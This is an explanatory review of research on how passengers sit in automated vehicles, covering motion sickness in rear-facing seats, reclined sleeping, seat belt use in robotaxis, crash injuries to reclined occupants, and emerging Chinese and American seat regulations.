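Salter, Diels and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles with Forward and Rearward Facing Seating Orientations*, measured the effect of seating direction with 20 people from a large engineering organisation. The participants held a mock business meeting, took notes and used their phones in a converted van, with a human driver behind a partition. Each person rode once facing forward and once facing backward, for 11 minutes on a motorway-style circuit and 17 on a winding urban one.

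| | Facing forward | Facing backward |
|---|---|---|
| Reported any symptom | 60% | 100% |
| Reported nausea | 10% | 75% |
| Average symptom score (0 to 3) | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Most of this sickness was mild, as the average scores show. The urban circuit was also harsher than most city trips, because the driver repeatedly went round a half-kilometre figure of eight. But backward-facing passengers felt worse even though they could see more of the outside, since the partition partly blocked the view ahead. This fits the idea that seeing where the car is going, rather than simply seeing out, helps reduce sickness. In another experiment, passengers who could not see out at all got equally sick facing forwards or backwards.

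A newer experiment found a smaller difference. *Rearward Seating Orientation Decreases Trust and Increases Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a van that a robot drove around a German test track at up to 100 km/h, braking hard for obstacles such as a cyclist and a pedestrian. Passengers played a word game on six trips of five and a half minutes each. On a scale from 0 to 20, sickness averaged 2.0 when they faced backward and 1.5 when they faced forward. The trips were short, with breaks of about seven minutes between them, and the averages leave out five of the original 51 participants, who withdrew with severe motion sickness.

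Most train passengers tolerate backward seats, but about 17 per cent refuse to use them. Salter and colleagues measured the motion of a train between Birmingham and Liverpool and found much gentler accelerations than on either of their road circuits. A car on a straight motorway moves more like a train, and their participants complained mainly about slow, winding driving. Backward seats are therefore most likely to make people ill in city taxis, even though the short trips might otherwise make them tolerable there.

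Whether a carriage layout works for a group depends on how many of its members get carsick. If 46 per cent of passengers get carsick, independently of each other, about three-quarters of groups of four would include at least two people who don't and could take the backward seats. In the other quarter, at least one person who gets carsick would have to ride backward.

Smoother driving and better suspension could reduce motion sickness. A warning before each bend could also help, but only if passengers notice it. In the German experiment, screens showed a live view of the road, with arrows for the next manoeuvre on some trips. The screens made no measurable difference to sickness or trust. Passengers were busy with their game and looked at the screens for only 3.6 per cent of the trip. A sound or a vibration in the seat would not require them to look up.

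People may also get used to riding backward. Salter's participants had rarely done it and at first found it unsettling to watch other cars close in on them, but this bothered them less on the way back. No one knows how many rides it would take for the nausea to fade. Reclining might also help, since some test-track research suggests it reduces motion sickness.

### Sleeping in the car

*Assessing Car Seat Posture through Comfort and User Experience* (Caballero-Bruno, Töpfer and colleagues, 2022) compared three seat positions for sleeping in a moving Volkswagen van. Ten people spent 15 minutes in each position at 30 km/h and imagined they were sleeping on a long trip. The table shows their average comfort ratings, from −3 for strong discomfort to +3 for strong comfort.

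| Recline angle | At the start | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees (upright) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 40 degrees (reclined) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 87 degrees (flat) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The upright seat was the most comfortable at first and the least comfortable at the end, so people who try seats briefly in a showroom could choose the wrong one. Nine of the ten participants preferred to lie flat for a long trip, and six chose the reclined position for short and medium trips. But the participants didn't have to fall asleep, and they all wore masks and full-body protective suits because of the pandemic, which probably made comfort harder to judge.

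*Sleep quality and comfort in fully automated vehicles* (2024) measured how 12 people slept in reclined and flat seats, given a four-hour window. They slept about as long in both, though slightly longer in the reclined seat. In the flat seat they tended to fall asleep sooner and spend more of their sleep in its deepest stage, but with so few people these were only trends. Most preferred the flat seat, so their preference may reflect how rested they felt more than how long they slept.

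The Volkswagen participants were happy to lie almost flat, while the drivers in the Makris experiment sat up from 42 to 38 degrees. The speed was the same, but the Volkswagen participants sat in the back behind darkened windows and had instructions to relax. The Makris drivers sat behind a steering wheel and had to take control again at the end of the run. Someone in the driver's seat may still feel responsible for the driving even when they have no duty to watch the road.

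### Comfort, habit or trust?

If people sit upright because they distrust automation, they should recline more when a person drives. Front-seat passengers in ordinary cars are a useful comparison because they have nothing to do and can usually lean back. Toyota's *Non-Driving Occupant Posture and Activities in Moving Vehicles* summarises a University of Michigan study that filmed 306 front-seat passengers on 2,733 trips in 75 cars. In 53 per cent of the cars, nobody moved the passenger seat.

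Those passengers had a human driver, so distrust of software can't be why they didn't adjust the seat. Habit is one possible reason. Another is that most trips were too short to make adjusting it worthwhile, since only one in twenty lasted more than 54 minutes. Passengers did rest more on longer and faster trips, which matches what the Makris drivers said about motorways. They also talked less and used their phones more as a trip went on, so people in a car arranged like a living room might not keep talking for long.

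The 2026 American experiment made a more direct comparison between a human-driven car and a driverless one with the same seats. People chose the same rows in both. This suggests that removing the driver did not change where they felt comfortable, but everyone rode in the human-driven car first and may have gone back to a familiar place. The driver's seat was also off limits in both cars. Only 19 people said riding in an automated vehicle had changed their seating preference, and they disagreed about whether the front or the back felt safer.

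For backward seats, the German robot-van experiment allows a rough estimate of how much trust matters. The odds that a passenger would be willing to use such a vehicle were 4.5 times as high facing forward as facing backward. In the experiment's statistical model, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of accepting a backward seat by 2.22. But facing backward lowered trust by only 0.17 points, from 4.88 to 4.71. The expected effect on the odds is therefore

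2.22^0.17 ≈ 1.15.

Including the small losses in enjoyment and perceived usefulness raises this to about 1.35, still far short of 4.5. The model's estimates are uncertain with only 46 people, but even the top of the range for trust would give a factor of only about 1.3. So lower trust during the ride explains little of the reluctance to sit backward. People may expect to feel sick on a longer trip, or may dislike not seeing where they are going.

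Sickness doesn't depend on distrust of automation, because Salter's participants felt ill with a person driving. Trust more plausibly affects reclining, since drivers themselves gave it as a reason. To separate trust from habit, researchers would need to let the same people choose their seat position over many rides, some with a human driver and some without.

Robotaxis already carry passengers with no one driving, but most research on those passengers has not been about how they sit. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders liked being able to change the temperature or the volume without asking a driver, and one was glad that nobody smoked or swore. Such interviews show what people enjoy about having the car to themselves, but not how often they slouch, lie back or turn sideways.

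### Do people fasten their belts without a driver?

On 94 per cent of trips in the 2026 experiment, riders had fastened their belts before asking the car to start. That is close to the 92 per cent belt use in American cars overall and much higher than in ride-hailing. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 57 per cent of passengers said they buckled up in ride-hailing vehicles, and other studies with figures as low as 26 per cent.

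The experiment probably overstates how often people would wear seat belts in a robotaxi. The car would not move until everyone had buckled up, and some participants said they don't usually wear a belt in the back but felt they had to. The presence of strangers and cameras may also have encouraged them. On the other hand, three of the six people who pressed the start button too early were already reaching for their belts.

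The shuttle in the 2024 experiment set off with unbelted passengers and sounded a chime that doubled in tempo after 10 seconds. According to the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, most people who heard the chime began to buckle up within about seven seconds. People riding in groups were more likely than those riding alone to buckle up before the shuttle moved, which is a concern for robotaxis, where a passenger may well be alone.

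Preventing a car from starting until people buckle up is not necessarily the best way to increase belt use. The United States required such an interlock for front seats in 1973, but Congress repealed the requirement the next year after drivers rejected the device. In an experiment by Kidd and Singer, a chime that continued until people buckled up raised belt use by 34 per cent compared with an intermittent chime, while locking the gearshift raised it by only 16 per cent.

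New seat positions may also need new belts, and most people say they would wear them. In Koppel's 2019 survey, 74 per cent were willing to wear a different kind of belt when not facing forward, and 81 per cent when reclined. In Shanghai, 63 per cent were open to an extra belt in a rotating seat, but many insisted that it be comfortable. The Volkswagen participants tried a belt with seven anchor points and reported the most discomfort from it when lying flat.

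## How do reclined and rear-facing seats change crash protection?

Drivers who leaned back on a test track settled at about 38 degrees on average, and people who want to sleep on a long trip mostly prefer to lie flat. Seat belts suit neither position well. In a frontal crash, a reclined person may slide under the lap belt, which then presses into the abdomen. If the belt holds the pelvis, the upper body can crush the lower spine instead. A rear-facing seat can protect its occupant well in a frontal crash, but the occupant depends on the belt when another vehicle hits from behind.

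### How a car protects someone sitting up

In a frontal crash at 50 km/h, a car stops in roughly a tenth of a second. The people inside keep moving forward until something stops them. A good restraint starts slowing them early and pushes on bones that can take the load.

The lap belt lies low across the pelvis, where two bony points at the front of the hips keep it from riding up. The shoulder belt holds the collarbone and ribs. In the first hundredths of a second of a crash, pretensioners tighten the webbing. When the shoulder belt force reaches a set level, often 3 to 4 kilonewtons (kN), a load limiter lets out some webbing so the belt breaks fewer ribs. The airbag catches the head and chest, and the front of the seat cushion resists the pelvis as it pushes forward and down.

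*Effects of seat pan and pelvis angles on the occupant response* (Grébonval, Trosseille and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers design and test crash protection with dummies whose torsos lean back about 25 degrees. A car can do well in these tests without anyone having checked what happens to a reclined passenger.

### What changes when the seat back goes down

When a person reclines, the pelvis rotates backward, including the bony points that should hold the lap belt. In a crash, the pelvis moves forward and the belt can slip over those points into the abdomen. This is called submarining, and it can injure the liver and other organs. A shoulder belt anchored to the car's door pillar also sits away from a reclined chest, so it restrains the person late and may slide up to the neck.

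If the lap belt stays on a reclined occupant's pelvis in a crash, the pelvis stops while the upper body behind it keeps moving. The upper body first compresses the spine along its length, then bends it by swinging up and forward. In simulations, Shen and Zhou (2025, *Mitigate lumbar crash injury of reclined occupants with assisted repositioning device*) found that the top lumbar vertebra, L1, was most at risk because its peak compression and peak bending came closest together.

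A simple model shows why the angle matters. Suppose the spine is a straight rod leaning back at an angle θ from the vertical, and the crash loads the upper body horizontally. The share of the load that acts along the rod is

sin θ.

Reclining a seat from 25 to 50 degrees nearly doubles the load along the spine. The relative load is 0.42 at 25 degrees, 0.62 at 38 degrees and 0.77 at 50 degrees.

A real lower back is curved and flexible, and people differ in how they curve it. The crash also swings the torso upright from its starting angle within about 65 milliseconds. The model leaves out bending and any load carried by the seat and shoulder belt. Most importantly, it assumes something holds the pelvis still.

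### What crash records show

Shen and Zhou cite American crash data in which fully reclined occupants had a 77 per cent higher fatality rate in frontal crashes than upright ones. Recline may not explain all of that difference, because people who lie flat in an ordinary car may also be more likely to be asleep on a fast road at night or not wearing a belt. The figure also describes only full recline, so it is weak evidence about the risk to someone at 38 degrees.

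Few people recline fully, so researchers have few real crashes to learn from. Brynskog, Östh and colleagues (2025) note in *Effect of occupant and restraint variability in reclined positions on submarining probability* that the samples are too small to show which seat or belt features would help. Researchers therefore rely on computer models and on sled tests with donated bodies.

### Tests with donated bodies

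In a study published in 2020, Richardson, Donlon and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested five average-sized male cadavers, reclined to 50 degrees, in a simulated 50 km/h frontal crash. The seat had a ramp under the thighs and an attached belt with pretensioners and a load limiter. This was better equipment than many cars have.

Only one of the five submarined, but three had lumbar fractures and four had injuries to the sacrum or tailbone, at the base of the spine. All five had a broken breastbone, and three had at least seven rib fractures.

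Baudrit, Uriot and colleagues (2023), a French team, tested three male cadavers at a greater recline, 58 degrees, in frontal impacts at 48 km/h. *Investigation of Potential Injury Patterns and Occupant Kinematics in Frontal Impact* reports that none submarined (slid under the lap belt), but all three had damaged lumbar discs or vertebrae. Two also had pelvic injuries, and in one of these the joints between the pelvis and spine had separated completely. The three had 0, 6 and 33 displaced rib fractures, a range too wide for their average to mean much.

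Neither series tested the same set-up with the seat upright, so it is unclear how many of these injuries came from reclining. Most body donors are also old and have weaker bones than a typical passenger. University of Michigan tests compared seat angles more directly. Shen and Zhou report that at 32 km/h, the risk of spinal fracture was higher at 45 degrees than at 25.

Small women may be more likely to submarine than average-sized men, but the Virginia and French series included only men. In *PMHS Sled Testing of Reclined Small Female Occupants*, Somasundaram, Driesslein and Pintar (2026) tested nine small female bodies, three in each of three set-ups, with the chest at 38 degrees and belts from production cars.

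The estimated chance of submarining (sliding under the lap belt) was highest with a stiff seat and nothing in front of the knees, and the wings of the pelvis bent inward and broke. A softer seat lowered that chance to moderate, but the pelvic wings still broke, often into several pieces. With a padded knee support, none of the bodies submarined, but the injuries spread to the back of the pelvis. The researchers acknowledge that three bodies per set-up are too few to rank the designs.

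### Why stopping the slide can hurt the spine

A belt that pulls on the pelvis can stop the upper body only if the lower spine carries the force between them. If the pelvis slides forward under the belt, which is called submarining, the spine carries less of that force and the abdomen carries more. Preventing submarining therefore increases the load on the spine.

Grébonval and colleagues showed this in simulations of an average-sized man at 40 degrees. They varied the tilt of the seat cushion and tried three pelvis positions at each tilt, from upright to slouched. The table shows in how many of the three positions the man submarined.

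| Cushion tilt | 50 km/h crash | More severe crash |
|---|---|---|
| 25 degrees | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 15 degrees | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 degrees | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the 50 km/h crash with the seat at 40 degrees, the force in the man's lumbar spine was 0.6 to 2.0 kN when he submarined (slid under the lap belt) and 2.6 to 3.0 kN when he did not. At an ordinary 22 degrees the force was 1.3 kN, so reclining made it 2.0 to 2.3 times as high when the belt held. The sine model predicts a factor of 1.7, which is a fair first estimate, but it cannot predict the low forces when he submarined.

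Submarining is still a bad way to protect the back because it can injure the ribs and liver. In the 50 km/h crash, the simulated man broke one to five ribs when he submarined and none or one when he did not. In the more severe crash, slouching on the 15-degree cushion led to submarining and a 45 per cent risk of at least a moderate liver injury.

The Virginia tests suggest that the same trade-off occurs in real bodies. In two bodies, the pelvis rolled forward during the crash, which arched the lower back and added to the compression. In two others, the pelvis rolled backward, so the spine could bend and was less compressed, but one of these was the body that submarined.

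### Why one passenger submarines and another doesn't

Two men of the same height and weight can have very different crash outcomes in the same seat. Brynskog and colleagues ran 369 simulations of a 50 km/h crash with the seat back at 45 degrees. They kept the simulated man at 1.75 metres and 77 kilograms but used 78 pelvis shapes and varied the seat and belt.

The angle of the lap belt had the strongest effect. A steep belt pulls the pelvis down into the seat, while a flat one slips over it more easily. By the paper's formula, each of these small changes increases the odds of submarining by about half:

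- a pelvis rotated 2 degrees further back
- hips 3.5 millimetres further forward on the seat
- a lap belt 1 degree flatter
- a cushion 1 degree flatter

The table applies the formula to a seat with a 15-degree cushion and no lap-belt pretensioner. Belt angles are measured up from the horizontal.

| Lap-belt angle | Chance of submarining, average pelvis | Pelvis rotated 16 degrees further back |
|---|---|---|
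| 70 degrees | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 60 degrees | Under 1% | 10% |
| 50 degrees | 10% | 85% |
| 45 degrees | 44% | 98% |

International rules allow lap-belt angles from 45 to 80 degrees on the buckle side, and American rules allow 30 to 75. A reclining seat could therefore be legal and still let an average man slide under the lap belt (submarine) almost half the time. Brynskog and colleagues suggest that the rules may need to require steeper belts.

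The percentages depend on a simplified seat with no airbag or knee support, and the formula misclassifies about one simulation in ten. It also covers only men of average height and weight. But the large effect of pelvis shape is a problem for safety ratings that use computer models, because two laboratories could each model an "average man" and disagree about whether he submarines in the same car.

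### Facing backward or sideways

The best direction to face depends on where the crash comes from. The table shows what mainly stops a belted person in each case.

| Crash | Facing forward | Facing backward | Facing sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the front | Belt and airbag | Seat back and head restraint | Belt, with the body bending sideways |
| From behind | Seat back and head restraint | Belt, and an airbag if fitted | Belt, with the body bending sideways |
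| From the side | Door and side airbag | Door and side airbag | Belt or seat back, depending on the side |

In a frontal crash, a rear-facing seat spreads the load over the whole back and supports the head, which is why infants ride facing backward. Adults could benefit too, because frontal crashes are often more violent than crashes from behind. But the seat has to be strong enough to hold a person's full weight in a severe frontal crash, which a forward-facing seat usually doesn't need to do. In a car with face-to-face benches, one row depends on its belts whichever end is hit, and there is no dashboard to hold an airbag or support the knees.

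Reclining affects someone facing backward differently. In a frontal crash, the force along the spine points towards the head, so it stretches the spine and pushes the person up the seat back. The belt has to stop them before their head passes the top of the seat.

In *Effect of Reclined and Rotated Seating for Automated Driving Systems*, Reichert and Kan simulated frontal crashes with seats at several angles. For people facing backward, the risk of serious injury was 25 per cent lower at 45 degrees of recline than at 23. For people facing forward, it was 28 per cent higher in a seat pointing straight ahead than in one turned about 15 degrees to the right. Turning the seat to the left may not help, because a shoulder belt crosses only one shoulder and may hold less well in that direction.

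These results are tentative because researchers have done only limited validation of the simulated people for crashes in rear-facing seats. The results also cover only frontal impacts, which favour rear-facing seats. To judge a carriage layout, engineers would have to combine the risks from impacts in every direction, weighted by how often each occurs.

### Belts, ramps and knee supports

Attaching the shoulder belt to the seat keeps it close to the chest as the seat reclines. This is probably necessary for anyone who reclines far back in an ordinary three-point belt, but the Virginia tests still produced severe injuries with the belt attached to the seat.

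A lap-belt pretensioner alone may not prevent submarining. In Brynskog and colleagues' simulations, a single pretensioner reduced submarining slightly, but the reduction could have been due to chance. They also describe a sled test with a reclined dummy in a production seat, in which a lap-belt pretensioner did not prevent submarining. Adding a second pretensioner on the buckle side and making the belt steeper prevented it, although the test can't show which change mattered more.

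A steeper cushion or a ramp under the thighs blocks the pelvis directly, but researchers disagree about how this affects the spine. Grébonval and colleagues found that a steeper cushion raised the lumbar force. In *Research on the Protection Function of Seat Cushion Restraint to Occupant*, Shang, Li and colleagues at the carmaker Geely found that, with the seat back at 45 degrees, tilting a rear cushion from 10 to 27 degrees cut the force on the lowest chest vertebra by about 40 per cent. However, the steeper cushion also raised chest compression to 16.9 per cent above a performance limit, and an airbag in the cushion gave no protection. The two studies used different seats and measured different parts of the spine, so both results may be right.

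Some researchers propose tipping the seat cushion up during the crash. In simulations reported in *大倾角坐姿乘员在汽车正面碰撞中的损伤* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), this greatly reduced strain in the liver and heart. But a cushion that tips in time is harder to build than a fixed ramp, and organ strain is only part of the risk.

A knee support prevented submarining in the tests with female bodies, but it has to be close to the knees. Reclined passengers often move the seat back to make room for their legs, and passengers on a carriage bench have nothing in front of them.

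Shen, Dai and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Review of Reclined Occupant Crash Injuries and Impact Protection* that it is difficult to protect a reclined person's whole body, even with improved three-point belts. The tests with donated bodies support this, at least for recline angles of 50 degrees or more.

### Can the seat sit up in time?

Ordinary seat motors are far too slow for the obvious solution of bringing the passenger upright before the crash. *车企装睡与糊弄的账，该结了* (杨, 2026) quotes a Chinese owner who has to wait 10 seconds for a reclined seat to return. If a car recognised an unavoidable crash one second ahead, its seat would have to move about ten times as fast.

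In simulations described by Shen and Zhou, the pelvis did not fully follow even when the seat back returned upright before impact, because the lower back is flexible. The lap belt could then still slip, and the spine might bend more than before. A false alarm would also jerk a sleeping passenger upright.

Shen and Zhou instead use the crash to swing the torso up. A plate or airbag in the seat back pushes near the L1 vertebra, which is meant to get the person upright in less than 50 milliseconds rather than 65. They simulated this with and without a shoulder belt. The table shows the risk of a lumbar fracture.

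| Crash speed | Lap and shoulder belt | Lap belt only | Lap belt and push | Both belts and push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 20.9% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 18.1% |
| 50 km/h | 66.9% | 54.3% | 32.4% | 51.8% |
| 70 km/h | 83.5% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 72.8% |

At 50 km/h, the risk fell from 66.9 to 32.4 per cent, but the simulated person in the better case had no shoulder belt. With one, the risk was still 51.8 per cent, because the belt held the torso back while the plate pushed it up. Cars would still need shoulder belts, so Shen and Zhou propose moving the upper anchor from the seat to the door pillar. The belt would then touch the chest only once the person was nearly upright.

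That is the opposite of attaching the belt to the seat, and a designer can't fully do both. A pillar anchor also makes the passenger's safety depend on the push working. The plate has to start at the moment of impact, so the car must detect the crash before it happens. An airbag could start 20 milliseconds later and use the same crash sensors as the front airbags.

### China's rules for "zero-gravity" seats

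Many Chinese cars already have seats that recline steeply, which makers market as "zero-gravity" seats. According to 杨, the number of models with them rose from 32 in 2022 to nearly 200 in 2026, although fewer than 1 per cent of users need to lie back while the car is moving. In *汽车零重力座椅热销 舒适与安全该如何兼顾？* (李, 2026), a salesperson says that the driver's seat locks on the road but the other seats can still recline under some conditions.

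Chinese reports often give the angle between the backrest and the seat cushion, which makes recline angles look much larger. To convert it:

recline angle = quoted angle − 90 + cushion tilt

A seat advertised at 124 degrees therefore has its backrest 34 degrees from vertical if the cushion is flat, or 49 degrees if the cushion is tilted up by 15 degrees. AutoTechInsight's *High-recline “zero-gravity” seats face new safety test requirements in mainland China* quotes 140 to 160 degrees, which would be 50 to 70 degrees from vertical with a flat cushion.

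Some of the Chinese injury figures should also be read with care. 金融界's *4.4倍重伤风险、碰撞冲击堪比5楼坠落，狂飙的零重力座椅该“刹车”了* (2026) reports tests in which the risk of serious injury was 4.4 times as high as in an ordinary sitting position. It also repeats a supplier's comparison of a 50 km/h crash in a flat seat to a fall from the fifth floor. That comparison mostly describes the speed of the crash rather than the effect of the seat, because anyone who falls about 10 metres lands at 50 km/h.

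On 26 May 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft of a mandatory seat standard, with comments open until 25 July. According to *'Zero-Gravity' Seats Under Scrutiny in China's Draft EV Safety Rules* (Li, Zhang and Park, 2026), the ministry said that when these seats are semi-reclined, "occupant safety in a collision may not be guaranteed". 金融界 reports that the draft would limit the driver's torso angle to 35 degrees, or 45 in a seat with special occupant protection. Above 80 km/h, a torso angle over 35 degrees would trigger a spoken warning lasting at least 60 seconds.

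On 10 October, four government departments published a separate, stricter text. 杨 reports that carmakers would have to use technical means to stop people from using zero-gravity, swivelling or bed positions while driving. 杨 treats the text as final, but Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026) calls it a draft. The text would require extra evidence on unusual designs from January 2027 for new models and by July 2027 for models already approved.

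On 2 November, the ministry published the version of the seat standard it plans to submit for approval and asked for comments again, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部公开征求《汽车座椅、座椅固定装置及头枕强度要求和试验方法》等5项强制性国家标准（报批稿）意见* (2026). Its limits may differ from those in the May draft. If both texts take effect, regulators will have to decide whether a protected seat may recline to 45 degrees while the car is moving or whether that counts as a banned zero-gravity position.

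China's consumer crash ratings will add a frontal test with a reclined occupant in their 2027 edition, according to Global NCAP's *C-NCAP marks 20th anniversary with launch of 2027 Protocol*. This gives carmakers a reason to improve protection instead of just locking the seat. The new ratings use computer models of the body as well as dummies, which is sensible because current dummies don't predict submarining reliably, as Brynskog and colleagues note.

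### American rules for cars without a driver's seat

In 2022, NHTSA amended its crash standards to cover cars without a steering wheel, and kept the protection requirements for anyone sitting where the driver would have been. A manufacturer whose design can't meet a standard can ask for an exemption. In August 2025, NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi, which has facing benches and no driver's seat, for demonstration use. Such exemptions don't establish how to test crash protection for the people riding in these vehicles.

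In *Potential Regulatory Approaches for Occupant Safety in Automated Vehicles* (SAE International, 2026), Thomas proposes ways to fill that gap. Many of the tests in the American standards focus on the front row, because most people sit there. In cars with facing benches or seats in a circle, Thomas expects people to use the rear row often too, and would extend the tests to both rows. The proposals cover front, side and rear impacts, head restraints and ejection from the car. They also address cars with no usable driver's seat.

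Thomas would also let cars skip some crash tests that use unbelted dummies if sensors check that everyone is properly belted before a ride. But a passenger who unbuckles mid-trip to lie down would have neither the belt nor the protection those tests are meant to ensure. The car would have to keep checking during the ride and stop safely if someone unbuckled.
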